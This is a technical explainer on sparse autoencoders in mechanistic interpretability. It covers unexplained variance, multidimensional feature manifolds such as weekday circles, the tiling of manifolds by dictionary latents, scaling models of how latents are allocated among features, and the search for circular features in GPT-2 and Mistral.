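# Multidimensional feature manifolds and the unexplained variance of sparse autoencoders

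## Sparse dictionaries, unexplained variance and multidimensional features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of another network, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can interpret. It is a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks. Each part is a direction in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and adding the parts back together never reproduces the original activity exactly. Since 2024, researchers have found that language models represent some concepts, such as weekdays, months and character counts, on circles or curves, which no single direction can represent. Researchers need separate evidence to attribute the missing activity to these shapes, because a set of directions can reproduce a circle almost perfectly and still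 describe its structure poorly.

### Activations and the autoencoder

A transformer, the network design behind current language models, turns each token of its input (a word or part of one) into a list of numbers and updates that list layer by layer. The list at a given layer is the activation vector, $x$, which has 768 entries in GPT-2 small and several thousand in Gemma 2 9B. A single entry seldom matches a recognisable property of the input. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that the model represents far more features (properties of the input, such as being written in French) than the vector has entries, so each feature has its own direction and the directions overlap slightly.

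An SAE is an attempt to recover those directions. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the basic version as

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

The encoder, on the left, subtracts an offset from the activation vector and computes one number for each candidate direction. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder, on the right, multiplies each direction (a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$) by its number and adds the results to get the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. A direction together with its number is a latent, and the full set of directions is the dictionary. Gao and colleagues' largest dictionary, trained on activations of OpenAI's GPT-4, has 16 million latents.

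An SAE has so many latents that it could reconstruct its input in uninformative ways, so training has to limit how many are active at once. One method penalises the latents' total activity, which gives the loss $\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$. A larger $\lambda$ means fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction, and the penalty also biases every active latent towards zero. Gao and colleagues instead use a top-k rule, in which the encoder keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero, and the loss is the reconstruction error alone. Researchers measure sparsity by L0, the average number of latents active on one input, which equals $k$ under the top-k rule.

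### Fraction of variance unexplained

The standard measure of what a dictionary misses is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). It divides the mean squared error by the variance of the activations, as in the formula that *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) sets out:

$$FVU = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \|x_i - \hat{x}_i\|_2^2}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \|x_i - \bar{x}\|_2^2}$$

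Here $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation vector. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, an FVU of 1 means the dictionary does no better than always predicting $\bar{x}$, and a value above 1 means it does worse.

Suppose four activation vectors lie in a plane at (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Their mean is the origin and their variance is (9 + 9 + 1 + 1)/4 = 5. A dictionary with one latent pointing right and one pointing left reconstructs the two horizontal vectors exactly but returns the origin for the two vertical ones. The mean squared error is (0 + 0 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.5, so the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is 0.5/5 = 0.1. The FVU is only 10% even though the dictionary loses half of its inputs, because the lost vectors are short.

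Something similar happens in real models, on a much larger scale. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) splits the FVU into a part along the single direction of greatest variance and a part for everything else, which it calls content. SAEs trained on Qwen-2.5-7B explain 99.96% of the total variance but leave 33.0% of the content variance unexplained. Across the models tested, SAEs with 64 active latents leave between 12% and 33% of the content variance unexplained. A low FVU on its own is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has captured most of what a model represents.

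The variance that a sparse dictionary leaves unexplained can matter a good deal for a model's predictions. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from their 16-million-latent dictionary, its predictions became only as good as those of a model trained with 10% as much computation.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, call the unexplained variance "dark matter" and divide it into a part that a linear map of the activation can predict and a remainder. Chris Olah of Anthropic had used the phrase more narrowly in the company's *Circuits Updates* (2024), for features too rare for any practical dictionary to learn. His team's dictionary of 13 million features had entries for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, while Anthropic's model Claude also had information about small coffee shops in them. Such rare features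 would leave variance unexplained even if each were a single direction, so a high FVU does not prove that features form circles or curves.

### The linear representation hypothesis as two claims

The design of an SAE rests on the linear representation hypothesis. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) separates this hypothesis into two claims, both built into the SAE's decoder. The first is that an activation vector is a sparse sum of features, meaning that many features exist but only a few are present on a given input. The second is that each feature is one-dimensional, a single number multiplying a single direction.

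Weekdays show how the claims can come apart. Put Monday at angle zero on a circle of radius 1, and each later day a seventh of a turn further on. Two coordinates fix the day. One does not: Tuesday and Sunday have the same horizontal position, 0.62. Tilting the axis pulls those two apart, but a line has two ends and a week has none, so days from opposite sides of the circle end up next to each other. The claim that every feature is one-dimensional fails here. The claim about sparse sums can still hold, because the point on the circle may be one term among many. On the word "Tuesday" in a French e-mail, the activation would be the weekday point, plus a direction for French, plus a direction for e-mail, and so on. Engels and colleagues accordingly rewrite the hypothesis as

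$$x = \sum_i V_i f_i$$

where $f_i$ is now a short list of numbers (two for weekdays) and the columns of $V_i$ span the small subspace in which the feature lives. They found circles of this kind for days and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B.

Any multidimensional feature can be written as a set of one-dimensional features, as Engels and colleagues acknowledge. They call a feature irreducible if it can be split neither into statistically independent parts nor into parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude might be independent and so count as two features, but the two coordinates of a weekday are dependent, since knowing one leaves at most two possibilities for the other.

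### Multidimensional features and nonlinear ones

The paper first circulated in May 2024 as *Not all language model features are linear*. That title conflated two departures from the hypothesis, being multidimensional and being nonlinear. Olah addressed the confusion in a July note, *What is a Linear Representation? What is a Multidimensional Feature?* He partly blamed his own team's earlier writing, which had defined linear representations in terms of directions and so confused being one-dimensional with being linear in the mathematical sense.

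Olah proposed keeping the word "linear" for representations with two properties: features that are present together add up, and a feature that is present more strongly has a longer vector in the same direction. A circle can satisfy both. Each point on it defines a ray from the origin. The angle of the ray gives the day, and the distance along it gives how strongly the model represents that day. Someone who only wants to detect Tuesday can still look for one direction. For this reason, Olah thought that most interpretability work could adapt to multidimensional features with little change, whereas a failure of linearity in the mathematical sense would mean going "back to the drawing board". He was tentative about the definitions, and suggested continuity as one test of whether a feature is multidimensional. If a model places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, there is more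 reason to describe the days as a circle than as seven separate features.

He also considered requiring that a linear function be able to read a feature back out of the activation. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng divide the hypothesis differently in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, separating this requirement of linear decoding from the requirement that features be stored linearly.

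After this discussion, Engels and colleagues added "one-dimensionally" to their title. In a footnote, they credit the discussion with producing a consensus on the two-part hypothesis and agree that their circles are linear in the sense that they lie in a low-dimensional linear subspace.

The values of a multidimensional feature trace out a curve or surface in activation space, called a feature manifold. Researchers count dimensions differently. Engels and colleagues call the weekday circle two-dimensional because it occupies a plane. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, would call it a one-dimensional feature manifold because a single number, the angle, locates a point along it.

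The clearest example of a representation that is nonlinear in Olah's sense comes from *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024). They trained gated recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one token at a time into a single hidden vector, to repeat sequences of up to nine random tokens drawn from 30 symbols. The smallest networks stored a token in the same direction whatever its position and encoded the position in the size of the vector, whereas the obvious linear solution would give each position its own subspace. In a simplified version, the sequence *a, b, c* would be stored as the vector for *a*, plus a tenth of the vector for *b*, plus a hundredth of the vector for *c*. The network outputs *a* because its term is the largest, then removes it from the hidden vector, which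 leaves *b* as the largest term, and so on. Csordás and colleagues call these onion representations.

To check this, they edited the hidden vector and counted how often the network produced the intended altered sequence. One edit swapped a subspace assigned to a single position, another swapped subspaces assigned to pairs of neighbouring tokens, and the onion edit replaced one token's vector with another's at the scale for that position.

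| Accuracy of the edit, by hidden size | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace per position | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Subspace per pair of tokens | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Onion | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

In networks with 48 or 64 units, only the onion edit works. The second position has no subspace of its own, because every position uses the same directions. Scaling a token's vector down moves the token to a later place in the sequence instead of weakening it. This breaks Olah's rule that scaling a feature's vector changes the feature's intensity, whereas a weekday circle is consistent with that rule.

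It is uncertain how far this carries over to language models. Linear solutions appeared as the networks grew, which might suggest that larger models are more likely to use them. Csordás and colleagues argue that large language models also pack a huge number of features into a comparatively small vector, so they could face the same pressure, but they did not test transformers. *Order by Scale*, a later study, presents evidence on whether relative magnitude encodes order in a controlled attention-only transformer, which is much simpler than a full language model.

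### Three costs of a manifold

Multidimensional features that are linear in Olah's sense can still cause different kinds of difficulty for a dictionary of single directions. A small calculation distinguishes these kinds.

Two hand-built dictionaries can represent the seven weekdays on a circle of radius 1 from the earlier example. One has four latents, pointing right, left, up and down (two per axis, because a latent cannot take a negative value). The other has seven, one pointing at each day. The four-latent dictionary reconstructs each weekday exactly if it can use two latents at a time, and the seven-latent dictionary does so with one, so both have an FVU of zero. Reconstruction error appears only if the limit on active latents is too tight for the dictionary. With only one latent per input, the four-latent dictionary has an FVU of about 0.18.

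Using seven latents where four would do is a separate problem. An ordinary sparsity penalty encourages it, because the total activity per day is 1 with seven latents and averages about 1.27 with four. Covering a manifold with many local latents is called tiling, and using a few latents that together form a basis of its subspace is called spanning.

The remaining problem is that both dictionaries are hard to interpret one latent at a time. When there are seven latents, one for each day, no single latent indicates that Sunday comes before Monday. The compact dictionary is hardly easier to read. Its rightward latent is active on Sunday, Monday and Tuesday, but nothing about that latent alone suggests a circle.

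So a dictionary can have close to zero error and still use extra latents and give a fragmented description. In the extreme case, Gao and colleagues note, an infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent per input could reconstruct everything perfectly but would be "completely structure-less and uninteresting". Gurnee and colleagues found a milder case in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, where ten latents closely reproduce a curve of 150 character counts but break it into pieces. They call the need to reassemble these pieces a "complexity tax". Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, likewise conclude that low reconstruction error does not guarantee that a dictionary recovers the manifold coherently.

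In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained SAEs on points from a circle and found that the loss kept falling slightly until the SAE was using dozens of latents to represent it. In a dictionary of fixed size, latents used for a common manifold are unavailable for rarer features, whose variance then stays unexplained. A manifold could therefore raise the total error even when its own reconstruction is excellent. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether SAEs trained on real language models behave this way.

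## What a sparse dictionary does with a synthetic circle

Researchers can work out how many latents an SAE should need for a synthetic circle, but not for a manifold in a language model, because they do not know beforehand which features the model's activations contain. For the circle, trigonometry gives the lowest possible error and sparsity penalty for a dictionary of any size. These values help explain what happened when Michaud, Gorton and McGrath trained SAEs on circles and spheres.

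### The error left by one active latent

Suppose points lie evenly around a circle of radius 1 and a dictionary has $n$ evenly spaced latents, only one of which can be active on each point. The following calculation does not come from a published paper.

Each point uses the nearest latent, which is at most an angle of $\pi/n$ away. If the angle between them is $\theta$, the latent can reproduce the part of the point that lies along its own direction, which has length $\cos\theta$. The part left over has length $\sin\theta$, so the squared error is $\sin^2\theta$. The variance of the points is 1, so the average squared error is also the FVU:

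$$\text{FVU}(n) = \frac{n}{2\pi}\int_{-\pi/n}^{\pi/n}\sin^2\theta\,d\theta = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{\sin(2\pi/n)}{4\pi/n}$$

For large $n$ this is close to $\pi^2/3n^2$, so doubling the number of latents cuts the error to about a quarter.

| Latents on the circle | 3 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 12 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FVU with one active latent | 0.293 | 0.182 | 0.064 | 0.050 | 0.023 | 0.006 |
| Mean L1 cost of exact reconstruction | 1.654 | 1.273 | 1.073 | 1.055 | 1.023 | 1.006 |

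With two active latents, the FVU is zero in every column. Each point on the circle lies between two neighbouring latents, and if these are less than half a turn apart, positive amounts of the two add up to the point exactly. Three latents are enough to meet this condition, so all the error in the table comes from allowing only one active latent.

In a real dictionary, all features share the limit on active latents. A top-k SAE with $k = 64$ has 64 active latents for everything the model represents at a token, so a second latent for the weekday means one fewer for something else. The SAE may therefore leave some error on the circle even though its dictionary could represent the circle perfectly.

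The same reasoning applies to higher-dimensional manifolds. If $n$ latents divide a manifold of intrinsic dimension $D$ into $n$ patches, each patch has a width of order $n^{-1/D}$. With one active latent, the error grows with the square of that width, so it is of order $n^{-2/D}$. For the circle, $D = 1$, which gives the $1/n^2$ found above. Halving the error takes about 1.4 times as many latents on a curve, twice as many on a surface and 16 times as many on an eight-dimensional manifold.

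### Why an L1 penalty rewards extra latents

An SAE with an L1 penalty has no fixed limit on active latents, so it could reconstruct the circle exactly with three latents. The penalty still favours more. To see why, take a point between two neighbouring latents whose directions differ by an angle $\varphi = 2\pi/n$, and let $t$ be the angle from one of them to the point. Exact reconstruction needs $\sin(\varphi - t)/\sin\varphi$ of the nearer latent on that side and $\sin t/\sin\varphi$ of its neighbour. The L1 cost is the sum of the two amounts, and its average over the circle is

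$$\frac{\tan(\pi/n)}{\pi/n}$$

The sum is the length of a path that goes from the origin to the point by moving only along the two latents' directions. As the directions get closer together, the path gets straighter and the sum approaches 1, the straight-line distance, as the table shows.

Going from 4 latents to 8 lowers the average loss by 0.22, and going from 8 to 24 lowers it by another 0.05. Adding any number of latents beyond 24 lowers it by less than 0.006 in total. The improvement from each added latent shrinks quickly but never reaches zero, so an SAE with spare latents can still lower its loss by placing more of them on the circle.

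Michaud and colleagues' toy SAEs fit this account. They trained dictionaries of 4, 8 and 24 latents on points from a circle, and the decoder directions packed more tightly around it as the dictionaries grew. The loss kept falling slightly, as the calculation predicts. If it had measured only reconstruction error, there would have been almost no benefit to using more than four latents.

### Hollow spheres and varying intensity

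On a circle, adding latents stops reducing the loss after a few dozen. Michaud and colleagues found that far more latents can be useful on higher-dimensional spheres. They trained SAEs on points from a hypersphere, the equivalent of a sphere's surface in $d$ dimensions, for 12,000 steps with 2,048 points per step. On the higher-dimensional hyperspheres, adding latents was still reducing the loss at 10,000 latents, all assigned to a single feature.

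Between 100 and 10,000 latents, the loss fell slowly, approximately following a power law $n^{-\beta}$ in the number of latents $n$. In six to eight dimensions, $\beta$ was about 0.05. At that rate, using a hundred times as many latents lowers the loss by about 21%.

Every point on these hyperspheres is the same distance from the origin, so the feature always has the same intensity. Features in language models, including weekday representations, vary in intensity. Michaud and colleagues therefore reran the experiment on thick shells, in one version with points at distances between 0.5 and 2 from the origin. The loss instead stopped improving at about $2d$ latents. The SAEs had apparently learned a basis of the subspace, with two latents for each axis. This happened with both ordinary ReLU encoders and JumpReLU encoders, which pass a value on unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and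 otherwise return zero.

Intensity alone does not make tiling less efficient. If a point moves twice as far from the origin, its L1 penalty doubles for every dictionary, so 24 latents keep their advantage over four. The encoder is a more likely explanation, as a short calculation illustrates (this one is not from the paper either). A ReLU latent can respond to a short arc of a hollow circle if its offset cancels the response everywhere else. Suppose a latent switches on within 15 degrees of its direction and has a value of 1 at the centre of its arc. If the point becomes 10% more intense, the value rises to about 3.9, and if it becomes 5% less intense, the latent switches off, so a latent of this kind cannot represent intensity accurately.

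Latents without an offset scale correctly with intensity, but each is active over half of the plane. However many of these latents are used, reconstructing the circle exactly requires an average L1 norm of the activations of at least $4/\pi$, or about 1.27, and four latents are enough to reach that minimum. In $d$ dimensions, $2d$ latents reach the corresponding minimum. This would explain why the curves flattened where they did.

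The explanation does not apply to a top-k encoder, which compares latents with each other rather than with a fixed threshold. Scaling a point does not change the order of the latents, so a top-k SAE can select the nearest latent at any intensity. Varying intensity might therefore do less to prevent tiling in top-k dictionaries, such as those Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4. The number of active latents also matters. Bhalla and colleagues found that changing the sparsity level moved dictionaries between spanning and dilution.

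### Dividing latents among many features

An experiment with a single synthetic manifold cannot show how much the rest of the dictionary loses when latents are used for that manifold, so Michaud and colleagues adapted a model from Brill (2024), *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*. Brill used the model to explain why the error of neural networks falls as a power of their size.

Brill treats a dataset as a collection of separate clusters, each with its own function to learn. The importance of the clusters falls as a power law, with the cluster of rank $k$ contributing in proportion to $k^{-(1+\alpha)}$. A network divides $N$ units of capacity among the clusters, and the error on a cluster of intrinsic dimension $D$ falls as $n^{-c/D}$, where $n$ is the number of units allocated to it. The constant $c$ is at least 2 for a model that approximates the function with constant pieces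 and at least 4 for one that uses linear pieces. A dictionary with one active latent resembles the model with constant pieces, and its exponent of $2/D$ matches the case $c = 2$.

The best distribution gives each new unit to the cluster where it would reduce error most. At first that is the largest cluster, but each further unit there reduces error by less, and eventually a new unit is more useful in the next-largest cluster. Brill tested the resulting formula on simulated clusters with a nearest-neighbour predictor. Among 2,000 random ways of distributing 500 units, the ones with the lowest error were close to the predicted optimum. Because the predictor was given each point's cluster and Brill set the distribution by hand, the test supports the mathematics more than the idea that a trained network would arrive at the same distribution.

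In Michaud and colleagues' version, clusters become features and units of capacity become latents. They make three simplifying assumptions: each latent is active only when one particular feature is present, its direction lies inside that feature's subspace, and the subspaces of different features are at right angles. The total loss then separates into one term per feature:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i p_i\,L(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N$$

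Here $p_i$ is how often feature $i$ is present, $n_i$ is its number of latents, and $L$ is the remaining loss when the feature is present, including the sparsity penalty. Features are ordered from most to least common, with frequencies $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and the loss on each feature follows $L(n) \propto n^{-\beta}$. A large $\alpha$ means that frequency falls quickly from one feature to the next. A small $\beta$ means that additional latents keep reducing the loss on a manifold even when it already has many.

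At the optimum, moving a latent from one feature to another cannot lower the loss. The saving from one more latent, which is proportional to $p_i n_i^{-(1+\beta)}$, must therefore be equal for all features that have latents. Solving for $n_i$ gives

$$n_i \propto i^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1+\alpha}{1+\beta}$$

Let $F$ be the number of features the dictionary finds. The rarest of them has about one latent, so feature $i$ has about $(F/i)^{\gamma}$ latents, and adding these up gives

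$$N \approx F^{\gamma}\sum_{i=1}^{F} i^{-\gamma}$$

The result depends on whether $\gamma$ is above or below 1. If $\beta$ is greater than $\alpha$, then $\gamma$ is below 1 and the sum grows in proportion to $F^{1-\gamma}$. The two powers combine to make $N$ proportional to $F$, so ten times as many latents capture ten times as many features. Michaud and colleagues call this case benign.

If $\beta$ is less than $\alpha$, then $\gamma$ is above 1 and the sum approaches a constant. In that case $N$ grows as $F^{\gamma}$, and the number of features found grows only as

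$$F \propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

Michaud and colleagues call this case pathological because the share of latents that represent something new shrinks towards zero as the dictionary grows. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the exponent is 1.05/1.5 = 0.7, so ten times as many latents represent about five times as many features. In a very large dictionary with these values, about a third of the latents would represent the most common feature, and about 70% would represent the ten most common. In one of their simulations of the pathological case, 100 million latents represented only 3 million features.

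The model also quantifies the error that tiling causes indirectly by leaving rare features without latents. In the benign case with $\alpha = 0.5$, a tenfold increase in latents reduces the loss from missing features to about 32% of its earlier value. With $\beta = 0.05$, this loss falls only to about 45%.

Researchers cannot recognise the pathological case from the total loss curve, because the curve is a smooth power law in both cases. The loss falls as $N^{-\beta}$ in the pathological case and as $N^{-\alpha}$ in the benign one.

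Some of the assumptions are idealised. In superposition there are more features than dimensions, so the features cannot all be at right angles and the third assumption cannot hold exactly. Real dictionaries also contain latents for combinations of features. The derivation gives every feature the same $\beta$, although a dictionary presumably contains both plain directions, which need one latent each, and several kinds of manifold. It also describes the best possible distribution of latents, which training may not reach.

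### Evidence from real dictionaries

Deciding which case applies to real SAEs requires knowing both exponents. Michaud and colleagues try to estimate them, but describe part of the attempt as highly speculative.

To estimate $\alpha$, they used Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs trained on Google's Gemma 2 models, and sorted the latents by how often each is active. Between the 100th and the 10,000th latent, frequency falls with a slope of −0.74 on logarithmic axes in a dictionary of 16,000 latents and −0.57 in one of 32,000. If each latent corresponded to one feature, they write, this would imply an $\alpha$ of about 0.5 to 0.7. But under their own definition, in which frequency is proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, these slopes give an $\alpha$ of −0.26 and −0.43. Taken literally, a negative $\alpha$ would make every dictionary benign, since $\beta$ is positive.

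The slopes are weak evidence in either direction, because tiling would change them. If 1,000 latents evenly tile a feature present on 1% of tokens, with one active at a time, each latent is active on only 0.001% of tokens. A very common feature would then look like a thousand rare ones, and the frequency curve would be flatter than the true one. Michaud and colleagues mention this distortion and two others: latents for combinations of features, and feature absorption, in which a latent for a general property stays inactive on some inputs because a more specific latent is active instead.

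Their other estimate of $\alpha$ comes from how language models scale. If models improve by learning ever rarer features, the exponent that relates a model's error to its size should reflect how quickly features become rare. Published values of this exponent are 0.07 and 0.34. With $\beta = 0.05$, ten times as many latents would capture 9.6 times as many features at the lower value and 6.1 times at the higher. The problem could therefore be negligible or substantial, depending on which value is used.

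The value of $\beta$ is also uncertain, even for hollow hyperspheres. The loss that Michaud and colleagues measured includes the sparsity penalty, which applies even when a latent points exactly at the input, because the latent must still be active. On a hypersphere of radius 1, the loss therefore cannot fall below $\lambda - \lambda^2/4$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. This constant makes the loss curve look flatter on logarithmic axes but doesn't affect where the next latent is most useful. The allocation depends on the exponent of only the part of the loss that latents can still remove.

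If that part falls as $n^{-2/D}$, $\beta$ would be roughly 0.25 to 0.4 for the hyperspheres on which Michaud and colleagues measured 0.05. For a circle it would be 2, far above the estimates of $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, only manifolds of more than four intrinsic dimensions would lead to pathological scaling. Weekday circles would waste some latents, but the waste would not grow to dominate the dictionary. This is an inference from the tiling formula, and trained SAEs may do worse.

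Michaud and colleagues also looked for tiling directly. If many latents tile a low-dimensional manifold, each should have a neighbour that points in almost the same direction. They computed the cosine similarity between each decoder direction and its nearest neighbour (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) in SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The similarities were well above those expected for random directions, but few were extremely high.

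Some dictionaries did have a small group of 10 to 100 latents whose similarity to their nearest neighbour was above 0.97. In a dictionary of 262,000 latents, Michaud and colleagues found that every nearest neighbour in this group was dead, meaning that it never activated in a sample of more than 250 million tokens, so these pairs cannot be tiling a manifold. Many of the live latents in the group respond to single digits or letters. Michaud and colleagues wonder whether the SAE began to tile a manifold during training and one latent of each pair then died because of the sparsity penalty, but they have no confirmed explanation.

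The test detects finely tiled circles more easily than coarsely tiled ones or high-dimensional manifolds. A similarity of 0.97 corresponds to an angle of 14 degrees, the spacing of about 26 latents around a circle. Twelve latents on a circle would be 30 degrees apart, with a similarity of 0.87, and would not look like near-duplicates. High-dimensional manifolds are even harder to detect because latents can spread out in more directions. By a rough packing estimate, 10,000 latents spread evenly over a hypersphere in eight dimensions would also be about 30 degrees from their nearest neighbours. The lack of near-duplicates in Gemma Scope is therefore good evidence against finely tiled circles, but weaker evidence against the manifolds that are most worrying under the allocation model.

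By contrast, in an SAE with 7,680 latents trained on one layer of the image classifier Inception-v1, a meaningful fraction of latents had a neighbour with very high similarity. This might be tiling or plain duplication. An L1 penalty does little to discourage duplication, because splitting an activation between two identical latents leaves the total activation unchanged.

Michaud and colleagues leave the question open, though they regard the shell experiments as probably the strongest argument against pathological scaling. If real features vary in intensity, and SAEs respond by learning a basis, then a feature in a $d$-dimensional subspace takes only about $2d$ latents. A circular feature would take four latents, where a plain direction takes one. The number of latents used this way would stay proportional to the number of features, however large the dictionary becomes. They do not treat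 the argument as conclusive, partly because some manifolds have few intrinsic dimensions but curve through many dimensions of activation space. A basis for such a manifold would need many latents active at once, and SAEs might find another solution.

### Dimension and curvature on other synthetic manifolds

A later experiment is relevant to the assumption that a manifold's shape determines how quickly adding latents reduces the error. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) generated 150 synthetic manifolds in a 128-dimensional space, 13 of them exactly flat. They varied intrinsic dimension, from 4 to 16, independently of curvature. They then trained top-k SAEs with 32 active latents and dictionaries of 256 to 4,096 latents.

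The sparse dictionary reconstructed the flat manifolds almost perfectly. This is expected from the circle example, because 32 active latents are enough to span a flat region of 16 dimensions. A curved manifold bends into additional dimensions, and 32 active latents may not cover them all.

Among manifolds with at least seven intrinsic dimensions, dimension alone accounted for 82% of the variation in how fast error fell as the dictionary grew, and curvature alone accounted for 9%. Curvature was the better predictor of the error that remained with 4,096 latents, accounting for 51% of the variation against 23% for dimension. The dependence of the rate on dimension agrees with the general form of $n^{-2/D}$, although the SAEs had many more than one active latent. The allocation model leaves out the remaining error because it assumes that the loss on a feature can keep falling towards zero.

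Zaher and colleagues found a related pattern in 844 Gemma Scope SAEs covering all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Wider dictionaries brought smaller improvements at layers where the activations were more curved. In the 9B model, curvature alone accounted for 93% of the variation between layers in the rate of improvement. Intrinsic dimension accounted for 81%, and because the two are correlated in real activations, the Gemma results cannot separate their effects. The amount of training also differed between narrow and wide dictionaries.

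These measurements describe the full distribution of activations at a layer, where many features overlap. They do not isolate the contribution of any one feature manifold or show how many latents a dictionary gives to common features and how many to rare ones. The answer to Michaud and colleagues' question about real SAEs depends on that allocation.

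## Weekday and month circles in GPT-2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B

Tiling uses up some of a dictionary's latents, but it also produces groups of latents that point in similar directions. Engels and colleagues searched for such groups in dictionaries trained on GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, without deciding beforehand which concepts to look for. They then edited the weekday and month circles inside running models to see whether the answers to date questions changed.

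### When a feature counts as multidimensional

Plotting two unrelated features against each other gives a two-dimensional cloud of points, so Engels and colleagues needed a rule for when such a cloud is a single feature. They consider every way of rotating and shifting the cloud and then dividing its coordinates into two parts, $a$ and $b$. The feature is reducible if any of these choices makes it separable or a mixture.

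A separable feature has statistically independent parts:

$$p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b)$$

Latitude and longitude are the example from earlier. Any normal distribution is separable too, because some rotation always removes the correlation between its coordinates.

In a mixture, one part is exactly zero on a share $w$ of the inputs, and those inputs do not overlap with the rest:

$$p(a,b) = w\,p(a)\,\delta(b) + (1-w)\,q(a,b)$$

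Here $\delta(b)$ puts all the probability at $b = 0$, and $q$ is the distribution of the remaining inputs. Dog breeds would be a mixture if each breed had its own direction, since a poodle has a value of zero along every other breed's direction.

Real activations rarely meet either condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues replaced the conditions with two scores. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the parts under any rotation:

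$$S(f) = \min I(a;b)$$

Mutual information measures how much knowing one part reveals about the other, and it is zero if the two are independent. For a two-dimensional cloud of points, it was estimated at each of 1,000 rotation angles using a grid of 40 by 40 cells.

The ε-mixture index is the largest share of points that fits inside a narrow straight band:

$$M_\epsilon(f) = \max_{v,\,c}\; P\left(|v\cdot f + c| < \epsilon\sqrt{E[(v\cdot f + c)^2]}\right)$$

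The vector $v$ sets the direction of the band, and $c$ sets its position. The band's width is proportional to $\epsilon$ and to the typical distance of the points from its centre line. The main tests use $\epsilon = 0.1$. If many points fit inside the band, part of the cloud is probably a feature of lower dimension. A strong candidate for an irreducible feature therefore has a high separability index and a low mixture index.

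If seven equally common weekdays are spaced evenly around a circle, no narrow band contains more than two of them, so the mixture index is 2/7, or 29%. The separability index is 1.95 bits, out of the 2.81 bits needed to identify a day. For four equally common seasons spaced evenly on the same circle, the separability index is zero, because rotating the circle by an eighth of a turn puts them at the corners of a square, (±0.71, ±0.71), where the two coordinates are independent. Under this definition the seasons would be two separate features, although they are arranged much like the weekdays.

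Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is purely statistical. They considered an alternative based on whether editing part of the representation changes the model's behaviour, but it requires a particular task and set of prompts, so it is unsuitable for an open-ended search.

The definition leads to their multidimensional superposition hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, an activation vector is still a sparse sum $x = \sum_i V_i f_i$ with many more features than the vector has entries, but each $f_i$ is irreducible and the subspaces are nearly perpendicular. If $u$ and $u'$ are unit vectors from two different subspaces, $|u \cdot u'|$ is at most some small $\delta$.

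Engels and colleagues prove that the number of nearly perpendicular subspaces can grow exponentially with the length $d$ of the activation vector. For subspaces of dimension $k$, the exponent in the number they can guarantee is proportional to $d/k^2$, so going from lines to planes divides it by four. If the guaranteed number is close to the true maximum, training would strongly favor giving each feature as few dimensions as possible. Their upper bound is much higher, so the proof does not show how strong this pressure is.

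### Searching a dictionary for circles

The search relies on the SAE tiling each circle. Engels and colleagues expect this because two latents spanning the plane would both have to be active on most inputs, which the sparsity penalty discourages.

The penalty in their Mistral dictionaries, which is the sum of the square roots of the latents' values, favours tiling even more strongly than the L1 penalty does. Suppose a point lies halfway between two latents that are very close together, so that each has a value of about 0.5. The L1 penalty is then almost the same as for a single latent aimed directly at the point, but the square-root penalty is $2\sqrt{0.5}$, or 1.41, compared with 1 for the single latent. The SAE can avoid most of this increase by learning enough latents to use one at a time.

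The search begins by grouping latents whose decoder directions have high cosine similarity. For GPT-2 small, Engels and colleagues took an existing dictionary of about 25,000 latents at layer 7 and used spectral clustering on these similarities to divide it into 1,000 groups. The Mistral dictionaries, with 65,536 latents each, were too large for spectral clustering, so the researchers linked each latent to its two nearest neighbours, removed links with a similarity below 0.5, and treated each connected set of latents as a cluster. This gave about 2,700 clusters at layer 8.

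Engels and colleagues next ran the SAE on many activation vectors and added up only the latents in one cluster, skipping inputs on which none of them was active. This removes whatever else the model represents at that token. They used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these partial reconstructions vary most, then plotted pairs of neighbouring components (the first against the second, the second against the third, and so on) and looked for shapes. For GPT-2 they also calculated the two irreducibility scores in each plane and ranked the clusters by the separability index multiplied by one minus the mixture index.

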